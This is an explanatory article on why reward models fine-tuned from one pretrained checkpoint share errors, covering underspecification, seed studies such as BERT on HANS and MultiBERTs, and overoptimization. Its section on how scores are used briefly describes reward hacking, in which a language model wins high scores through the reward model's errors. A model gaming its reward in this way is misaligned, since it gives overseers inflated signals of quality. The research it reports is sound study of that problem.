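# Why reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model fail alike: underspecification and inherited features

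## What a reward model takes from its pretrained model and what it learns from preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges because people can't rate every answer that a model produces during training. They usually build one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues the network's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case records of which of two answers somebody preferred.

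Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. Reward models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint will disagree about some answers and make the same mistakes about others. Disagreement is a sign that a score is unreliable, but there is no such sign when all the models make the same mistake. Many reward models have common origins. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

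### From language model to reward model

A language model converts the text before it into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state at the end of the answer by a weight and adds up the results to give a single output. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models. Replacing the last layer reduced models of 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters to reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion.

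The only new part of a reward model is its head, which is tiny. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so a linear head for it needs about 2,048 weights. The rest of the network has roughly a billion, which all come from the checkpoint. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning method, froze the Llama network and trained only a somewhat larger head, of about a million parameters, on 8,000 preference pairs. The score of such a model can depend only on properties of the text that the checkpoint's hidden state already contains. Other developers let training adjust every weight, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. This loosens the constraint, and much of the research since 2019 has tried to find out by how much.

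The training data consist of triples: a prompt, the answer that a judge chose and the answer that the judge rejected. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to scores. If two answers to one prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the judge choosing the first. Training reduces a loss, which for one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. The loss here is 0.31 if the judge chose the first answer and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. If the scores are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whichever answer the judge chose.

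The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the preferences equally well, which makes the raw scores of two reward models hard to compare. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

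A free constant is easy to fix. A harder problem is that the loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the data. Those scores depend on how the network generalises, and the network started as the pretrained checkpoint.

### Two very unequal bodies of data

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's recipe for training reasoning models, built its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with one pass through 82,000 preference pairs. Pretraining for the Qwen2.5 family used 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). If each preference pair is 2,000 tokens long, the pairs total 164 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining text. The labels hold far less, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and 82,000 bits fit into about ten kilobytes.

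Some preference sets are much larger. Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs, all but about a million of which were curated automatically. Assuming the same length per pair, that is 52 billion tokens, which is only 0.3% of 18 trillion.

The amount of data in each stage doesn't by itself show how much that stage influences the reward model, because every preference pair bears directly on the score and most pretraining text does not. Keeping the preferences fixed and changing the starting model is a better test. In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s comparison, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.0% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 95.2% with the 72-billion one, and the smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality. Accuracy also differed between models of the same size. At 14 billion parameters, a checkpoint from the newer Qwen3 family reached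 91.7% in its better mode, against 93.2% for Qwen2.5. *Nemotron-Cascade* also tested a 72-billion-parameter checkpoint already trained on 15 million preferences. It did better early in training, but the ordinary checkpoint caught up and finished about a point ahead.

So the checkpoint affects how many mistakes a reward model makes. Average accuracy cannot show whether two models make the same ones.

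### What a seed changes

Coste and colleagues trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, a random number that set the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the preference data. The five models shared the starting weights of the whole network beneath the head, along with every prompt, answer and label, the loss, and the number of passes through the data. That network had also gone through supervised training on 10,000 example answers before reward training began, so all five models started with any habit it acquired there.

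A pretraining seed sets the language model's initial weights and the sample of text it is pretrained on. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. No copy completed a full pass through the corpus, so each learned from different documents, but all the documents came from C4, a filtered crawl of the web. A new pretraining seed therefore changes more than a new fine-tuning seed but less than a switch from, say, Meta's Llama to Google's Gemma, which also changes the corpus and architecture.

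### How the score is used and where errors matter most

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from a language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, collected no new human judgements for its RLHF stage. It used one of Liu and colleagues' finished reward models to score every answer during training, and subtracted a penalty for length.

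Best-of-n and RLHF both move the distribution of answers away from where it started. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16 and about 8.4 for n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste and colleagues used. RLHF commonly maximises the average score minus λ times the divergence, so a larger λ means a larger penalty for moving away. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/λ), so errors in the score have an exponential effect. One undeserved point multiplies an answer's odds relative to a correctly scored answer by 2.7 when λ = 1, and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.1.

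*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a distribution shift in RLHF. The reward model is trained on answers from one language model but then applied to answers from another, which drifts further from the first with every update. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a similar problem with prompts from outside the reward model's training data, which often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. Its RLHF training therefore used only prompts from the preference set and left out mathematics, where answers could be checked in other ways.

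Selecting answers by score makes the reward model's errors more harmful because it favors overrated answers. In a toy case, true quality and the reward model's error vary independently across answers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will on average score 2.5 points above the mean, and half of that is error, because the top answer is usually both good and overrated. Researchers call it reward hacking when a language model gets a high score through the reward model's errors rather than through better answers.

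In the toy case, true quality never falls as n grows, but in experiments it does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This suggests errors far from the preference data are larger, or more extreme, than a fixed bell curve allows.

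Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with n as high as 8,192, and the curve fitted closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%, so more preference data helps only a little under heavy optimisation. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining error comes from the checkpoint, since all the reward models of a given size started from the same Qwen3 model.

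### Three parts of an error

Let the error of a reward model on input x (a prompt with an answer) be its score minus the score that the answer deserves, once both are on the same scale. For the model that comes from checkpoint p and fine-tuning run f,

error(x) = b(x) + u_p(x) + v_pf(x).

The first term, b, is the common error, which is the average error over all the checkpoints and runs being compared. The checkpoint error u_p is the average error of runs from checkpoint p minus b. The run error v_pf is the remainder, which is specific to one fine-tuning run. The formula is true by definition, and the open question is how large each term is and on which inputs.

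The scores below are invented. They come from two checkpoints, A and B, with two runs each.

| Answer | Deserved score | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | Errors present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded to twice its length | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Common: +2 |
| Laid out as a list | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Checkpoint: +1 for A, −1 for B |
| Oddly worded | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Run: +1 or −1 |
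| Confident but wrong | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | All three |

The four errors in the last row average 1, which is the common error. The errors average 1.5 for the runs from A and 0.5 for those from B, so the checkpoint errors are +0.5 and −0.5. The rest is run error, which is half a point up or down in each run. Run 2 from B gives the right score only because its three errors cancel.

Suppose the three parts vary independently across inputs with the same variance. Two models from one checkpoint share two of the three parts, so their errors correlate at 2/3. Models from different checkpoints share only b, so their errors correlate at 1/3. In the toy case of best-of-16, where the winning answer carried 1.25 points of error on average, a second reward model from the same checkpoint would repeat 0.83 of those points, and one from another checkpoint would repeat 0.42. Averaging also reduces error more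 when the models come from different checkpoints. If a single model has an error variance of 3, the mean of five runs from one checkpoint has a variance of 2.2, and the mean of five models from five checkpoints has a variance of 1.4. The equal variances are an assumption for illustration and need not hold in real data. With real errors, the correlation across checkpoints gives b's share of the error variance, and the extra correlation within a checkpoint gives u's share.

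Real errors are hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the score a response deserves. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the common error, b, so disagreement between models can reveal checkpoint and run error but never the common error. Researchers use this disagreement to detect underspecification, which means that training can return many models that are equally good on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The common error can only be found by comparison with an outside standard, such as fresh human judgements or a much larger model, and that standard may have errors of its own.

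The common error, b, includes the effects of everything the models share, including the preference labels. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and if annotators favour long answers, every model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. The loss and the architecture also contribute to b, as does any pretraining text the checkpoints have in common. Because of this shared text, the division between b and the checkpoint error, u, depends on which checkpoints are compared. Among five T5 models pretrained on samples of C4, a bias that all of them learn from the corpus counts as common error. If one of those models is compared with a model pretrained on a different corpus, the same bias can show up as checkpoint error.

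## A hundred runs from one checkpoint and the idea of underspecification, 2019 to 2021

The simplest way to measure run error is to fine-tune one checkpoint many times. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained classifiers rather than reward models, but their setup was much like the one Coste and colleagues later used for their groups of five.

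The pretrained network was BERT, a language model from Google. The task was natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", while living in a town neither implies nor rules out having a house there. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Each run made three passes through the data and could change every weight. The runs differed only in their fine-tuning seed, which set the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples.

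### What the runs had in common

On 9,815 held-out MNLI examples, the worst run got 83.6% right and the best got 84.8%. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 examples and wrong on the same 526. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

These figures imply that runs share most of their errors. A run with 84% accuracy makes about 1,570 mistakes on this set, and the 526 mistakes that every run makes are a third of that total. Pairs of runs share far more. Two runs label 6.9% of the examples differently, including every example that only one of them gets wrong. So on average, each run is wrong where the other is right on at most 3.45% of examples. Since its error rate is 16%, the other run repeats at least 78% of its errors.

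Some of the 526 examples are arguably errors in the dataset. In one, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis is that a report gave this figure. The dataset labels the pair an entailment, although the premise doesn't mention a report. Other examples need knowledge that a model might lack, such as how long a forearm is or what nodding looks like, and one requires counting. McCoy and colleagues could not explain a few of the failures. For example, every run failed to label "Clearly, yes" as entailing "Obviously, the answer is yes".

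The runs may have been even more alike than the range of accuracies suggests. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers tens of thousands of times and split the test set in two. After full training, the seeds that did best on one half did almost no better than average on the other. Jordan found that each test example has its own error rate across runs, and that mistakes on different examples are nearly independent. If ε is an example's error rate, the variance of accuracy on n examples is therefore about the sum of ε(1 − ε) over the examples, divided by n².

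The same formula gives a rough check on the BERT runs. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets an example right is 2ε(1 − ε), so the 6.9% disagreement means that ε(1 − ε) averages at most 0.0345. The standard deviation of accuracy would then be at most 0.19 percentage points, and 100 draws from a bell curve that narrow would span about 0.9 points, compared with the actual span of 1.2. Luck with this particular test set could therefore explain most of the gap between the best and worst runs on MNLI.

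### Where the runs came apart, and where they didn't

McCoy and Linzen had already built a second test, HANS, with Ellie Pavlick, to catch models that rely on shortcuts. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words tends to follow from it, so a model can do well by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap. Two narrower shortcuts are to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or when it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. HANS has 30 kinds of sentence pair, and the shortcuts are right on half of them and wrong on the rest. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into one label, non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

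On examples where the shortcuts work, every run scored at least 93% in each of the three broad groups. The table shows seven of the kinds of examples on which the shortcuts fail. In each, the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
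| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Conditional clause | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
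| Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Reduced relative clause | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A subject–object swap keeps the words of the premise but reverses who did what to whom. One run accepted every hypothesis formed this way, while another rejected two thirds of them. A developer could not have used the MNLI scores to tell which run was which.

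The passives show the opposite pattern. The subject of a passive sentence receives the action, so in the table's example the managers helped the senators. All 100 runs nearly always accepted the reverse, that the senators had helped the managers. They also accepted correct hypotheses about passives at least 99% of the time, so they had not simply read the sentence backwards. Disjunctions produced a similar failure. A sentence that joins two claims with "or" commits the speaker to neither, but the runs accepted the second claim as if the word had been "and".

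A simple rule about word order can't explain why the runs differed on swaps but not on passives. A run that had learned to reject any hypothesis with the nouns reversed would do well on swaps, but it would also reject the correct reading of a passive, which reverses the nouns too, and no run did that.

In the error formula, run error is large on swaps and close to zero on passives. The failure on passives must be common error or checkpoint error, which an experiment with a single checkpoint cannot separate.

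McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima that fit MNLI about equally well, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. That would explain the swaps, but not why all 100 runs reached solutions that fail on passives. They conjectured that models would vary even more if researchers repeated the pretraining too. Later work on basins, regions of weight space where the loss stays low between solutions, tests the idea of many local minima.

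### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave underspecification a formal definition, and the swaps are one case of it. A training pipeline takes data from a distribution P and returns a predictor f from some class of functions F. Developers judge f by its risk, which is its average loss on new data from P:

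R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Let F* be the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest possible. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This is harmless if they all behave alike wherever people use them. If they don't, a held-out test can't distinguish a good member from a bad one, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one the pipeline returns.

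Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on a disease and the average number of days D that they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 5. Both versions fit the early data perfectly, but the standard equations predict that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 15% in the second. More early case counts would not help much to distinguish the two, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

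Nobody can write down F* for neural networks, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained the same model several times with small changes, usually just a new seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran stress tests, which measure specific behaviours that the held-out data do not cover. They looked for large variation in the results that held-out scores did not predict and that reflected systematic differences between models rather than noise.

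One of their experiments used 30 fine-tuning runs from a single checkpoint of Big Transfer, a large image model. Accuracy averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. It averaged 52.0% on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Pairs of runs disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet pictures and 25.3% of ObjectNet pictures, but shared errors rose nearly in proportion. By the same arithmetic as for MNLI, two runs shared at least 77% of their errors on ImageNet and at least 74% on ObjectNet.

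Training with different seeds may also reach only a small part of F*. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, added a term to the loss that pushes models trained side by side to respond to different features of the input. When they trained models to answer questions about pictures, they obtained three that gave the same answers on most of the data but relied on different parts of the image. Ordinary training with new seeds does not always produce such variety.

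Teney and colleagues also proposed a measure called the degree of underspecification. It is the share of a model class's volume occupied by the largest set of models that have low training and validation loss but almost always disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. They define it for yes-or-no tasks, where it is too strict if taken literally, because a set in which every pair disagrees on almost every input can have at most two models. The idea is still useful, and it differs slightly from two older ones in statistics. A Rashomon set contains all the models with nearly the lowest loss, and predictive multiplicity means that such models give conflicting answers on in-distribution data. Underspecification, as Teney and colleagues use the term, concerns the models' predictions on out-of-distribution data.

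### Failures that the data force and failures that they don't

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecified failures with structural ones. A structural failure occurs when the training data favour the wrong behaviour, so a predictor without the fault would score worse on held-out data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, which made the ink a good clue in the training pictures, but in use the classifier would be given lesions that no doctor had marked yet. Two classifiers trained in the same way should both learn to use the ink. Similarly, reward models trained on the choices of annotators who prefer long answers should all learn to score long answers higher.

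An underspecified failure occurs when the pipeline happens to return a worse predictor even though a better one would score just as well on the same data. Identically trained predictors can differ in such cases, and D'Amour and colleagues use that variation as their evidence.

A failure that comes with the checkpoint is hard to classify as either structural or underspecified. Suppose the runs fail on passives because of how this one BERT checkpoint represents them. A classifier that understood passives should do at least as well on MNLI. If so, F* contains better predictors and the failure counts as underspecified. But none of the 100 fine-tuning seeds produced one, so the failure looks structural to anyone who varies only that seed.

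Whether a failure shared by every run counts as underspecification depends on where the pipeline begins. If the pipeline includes pretraining, a different pretraining seed might give a checkpoint without the problem, and the failure is an ordinary case of underspecification. If it starts from a downloaded checkpoint, as most reward-model training does, someone else has already made the arbitrary choice of seed, and every run inherits the result. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator because variation between seeds shows that a behaviour is underspecified, but a lack of variation doesn't rule it out.

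| Source of the failure | Do the data force it? | Across fine-tuning seeds | Across pretraining seeds | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training labels reward it | Yes | Same | Same | Common |
| Every checkpoint in the comparison has it | No | Same | Same | Common |
| One checkpoint has it | No | Same | Varies | Checkpoint |
| One run happened to learn it | No | Varies | Varies | Run |

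The top two rows look identical in any experiment that changes only seeds. To distinguish them, researchers have to find a predictor that avoids the failure and still scores well. D'Amour and colleagues did this for a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine more than a patient's condition. When they removed the time from the input and retrained the model, held-out performance stayed the same, so the model had not needed the time to score well.

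### Repeating the pretraining

To separate the effect of the checkpoint from that of the fine-tuning run, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, five times on the same text with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. Accuracy on one of the MNLI test sets stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% across all 100 models. The rank correlation between that accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so choosing the best model on MNLI would not have helped on HANS.

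They also tested for gender stereotypes, using a task in which a model rates how similar two sentences are. They paired "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", then compared the two ratings. A model that uses stereotypes will rate the sentence about the man as more similar. Across 100 models, the correlation between this difference in ratings and the actual proportion of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the task itself ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

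D'Amour and colleagues measured the influence of pretraining with an F statistic, the ratio of the variance between checkpoints to the variance among runs from the same checkpoint. (Their table captions invert the ratio, but the printed p-values fit only the version given here.) F is about 1 when the pretraining seed has no effect. F overstates the checkpoint's effect on a single run because each checkpoint's average covers 20 runs. The pretraining seed's share of the variance is roughly (F − 1)/(F + 19).

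For accuracy on HANS, F was 4.95, so the pretraining seed accounts for about a sixth of the variance and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. The pretraining seed's share was 30% for gender stereotypes in the similarity task, 55% for a version of MNLI with spelling errors, and 3% for the ordinary MNLI test. Five checkpoints are too few to estimate these shares precisely. A standard 95% interval for the HANS figure runs from about 3% to 67%, and D'Amour and colleagues doubt that the F-test's assumptions hold. Still, the pretraining seed clearly mattered on most of the stress tests. Even before fine-tuning, the five checkpoints' overall scores on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes in language models, spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard.

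Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the exercise with more checkpoints. They pretrained the smaller BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task. They measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer to the same question. The table converts their figures to show how often the models disagreed.

| Test | Disagreement, same checkpoint | Disagreement, different checkpoints | Share of the variation due to the checkpoint |
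|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| HANS, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 2.9% | 4.4% | 34% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8.5% | 10.3% | 17% |
| Small entailment dataset (RTE) | 25.7% | 27.0% | 5% |

The last column follows from the error formula. The rate at which two models disagree is twice the variance of their answers. Models from one checkpoint differ only through run error, so the increase in disagreement from one column to the next measures the checkpoint's contribution. The checkpoint contributes about a third of the variation, both on MNLI and on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail. McCoy and colleagues were right that repeating the pretraining would add variation, but most of the variation was there without it.

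These results don't measure how many errors the models share, but a rough estimate is possible for MNLI, where MultiBERTs models averaged 84.4% accuracy. Two models from the same checkpoint must share at least 79% of their errors, almost exactly the figure for the 100 runs of 2019, while two models from different checkpoints must share at least 68%. Most of the shared errors therefore remain when the checkpoint changes.

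The choice of checkpoint could greatly affect accuracy out of distribution. Sellam and colleagues found that accuracy on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. However, they pooled all the failing constructions, so their results do not show whether any checkpoint avoided the problem with passives.

The checkpoint had much more influence in another of their experiments, on gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. They froze BERT and trained only a small classifier on top, five times per checkpoint. They measured bias as the correlation between the model's choices and the real gender balance of each occupation. The checkpoint averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages of five runs drawn at random, regardless of checkpoint, had a standard deviation of 0.05. These figures imply that the pretraining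 seed accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance between single runs, even after allowing for rounding. To check that one apparent outlier was real, they trained 25 more classifiers on each of several checkpoints. Two checkpoints that differed only in their seed averaged 0.37 and 0.57.

D'Amour and colleagues had used a similar pronoun test on fine-tuned models, and their F statistic implies a share of about 26%. The two studies used different sizes of BERT and slightly different measures of bias, so freezing the network may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, one would expect such a gap if fine-tuning the whole network lets each run move further from its checkpoint.

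More pretraining on different text could also change the bias. Sellam and colleagues continued training each checkpoint for 50,000 steps on sentences in which they had randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Accuracy on the pronoun task barely changed, from 62.6% to 62.3%, so the models did not need the stronger bias to reach that accuracy.

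### Seeds in newer models

BERT is small by current standards, and some of its instability was a problem of fine-tuning technique. Jordan fine-tuned both public versions 1,000 times on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. After removing the noise due to the limited test set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, so the larger model's runs differed in quality even on data like the training data. Jordan also found real differences between image classifiers when the test distribution changed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches of the same objects.

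Recent measurements still show large effects of the seed on small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. The variance it reports for RTE, the task on which MultiBERTs models agreed least, corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.3 points. No seed was consistently better than the others.

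In newer generative models, the seed can change behaviour that matters for safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions with no harmful content, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The largest gap was for a Llama model that fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers.

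Fine-tuning made all of Fraser and colleagues' models more harmful on average, and only the size of the increase varied between runs. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions raised harmfulness much less, which suggests that most of the shared increase came from the new data rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

Those models used LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The seed still matters when there are fewer weights to train. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA recipe with fixed data, settings and number of steps, and removed randomness from the answers so that any spread had to come from training. The spread was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. If the runs were equally good and erred independently, as in Jordan's account, the spread would be no larger than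 the sampling error, so these runs must have differed in quality. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds per model to separate training randomness from inherited tendencies in a study of cognitive biases. It concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them.

There is less evidence on pretraining seeds, because pretraining a large model repeatedly costs too much. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. It measured the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions at many points in pretraining. At first, models with different seeds grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though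 every model was still improving. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did.

This convergence was uneven, so it may not mean that checkpoint error shrinks as models grow. Models came to agree on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They ended pretraining further apart on rare tokens than they had been at the start, with random weights, and they remained less alike on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The largest model in the study is less than half the size of Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unclear whether the remaining differences would disappear in the larger checkpoints that developers now use for reward models.

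## Why fine-tuned models stay near their checkpoint, from 2020

Any two of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs made mostly the same errors. One possible reason is that fine-tuning leaves a network close to its pretrained checkpoint. Since 2020, researchers have measured how close it stays and what two runs from the same checkpoint still have in common after fine-tuning.

### Image models from the same weights

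In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned some copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, from weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained others from random weights. The new tasks were to diagnose five conditions from chest X-rays and to name the objects in photographs, clip art and quick sketches. In every run, the last layer started with new random weights, as the scalar head does in reward-model training.

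They report that models fine-tuned from the same weights make similar mistakes, but their counts are weak evidence that the shared weights are the cause. On clip art, about 16% of each fine-tuned model's mistakes were on images that the other got right, compared with 13% for two models trained from scratch. But the scratch models got 42% of the images wrong and the fine-tuned ones only 26%, so more of the scratch models' mistakes would overlap by chance. Allowing for this, the counts imply that errors correlated at 0.79 within the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 within the scratch pair. On X-rays, the fine-tuned models' mistakes overlapped slightly more for all five conditions, with an average of 19% unshared, compared with 22% for the scratch models. Two networks can therefore share most of their mistakes, the common error in the error formula, without sharing pretrained weights, presumably because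 they share the images, labels and architecture.

Inside the networks the contrast was much sharper. Neyshabur and colleagues compared features with centered kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate it for one layer, one passes the same n images through both networks and makes an n × n table for each, whose entries are the dot products between the layer's activations for each pair of images. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, call them K and L. Then

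CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is 1 if both layers place the images in the same arrangement, up to rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. It doesn't require anyone to work out which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other.

| Pair of models, chest X-rays | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
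|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fine-tuned from the same weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Both trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned models had much more similar features, but the similarity fell to 0.16 in the last stage, just below the new output layer. A reward model's head also takes its input from the top of the network, so fine-tuning runs may share fewer features there than in lower layers. At every stage, the two fine-tuned models also resembled each other more than a fine-tuned model resembled the checkpoint, so the runs must have made some of the same changes. On clip art, this greater resemblance held only at some stages.

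The distances between weights support the same conclusion. On clip art, two fine-tuned models ended 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch. A fine-tuned model ended 157 units from the checkpoint. If both runs had moved that far in unrelated directions, they would have ended 157 × √2 = 222 units apart. The actual distance of 178 implies that they shared about 36% of their movement, measured by squared length. The same calculation gives 31% for photographs, 37% for sketches and 64% for X-rays. So runs share part of their movement away from a checkpoint, just as reward models share part of their error, and the rest is specific to each run.

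### Straight lines between solutions

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested whether two trained models lie in the same basin. Given two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B, they built the mixtures

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1 and measured how well each mixture performed. Mixing weights in this way could easily ruin a network, since its output isn't a linear function of its weights. If performance drops along the way, there is a barrier between the two models.

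They found clear barriers between models trained from scratch but none between models fine-tuned from the same weights, and some mixtures of two fine-tuned models did slightly better than either model. They define a basin as a convex region in which the loss stays close to its average and outside which it rises. For photographs, the region containing two fine-tuned models had an average error rate of 21.1%, and a typical point in it was within 0.4 percentage points of that. Even models fine-tuned on different kinds of picture seemed to share one basin. A mixture of a model trained on photographs and one trained on clip art did better on clip art than the straight-line average of the two models' scores.

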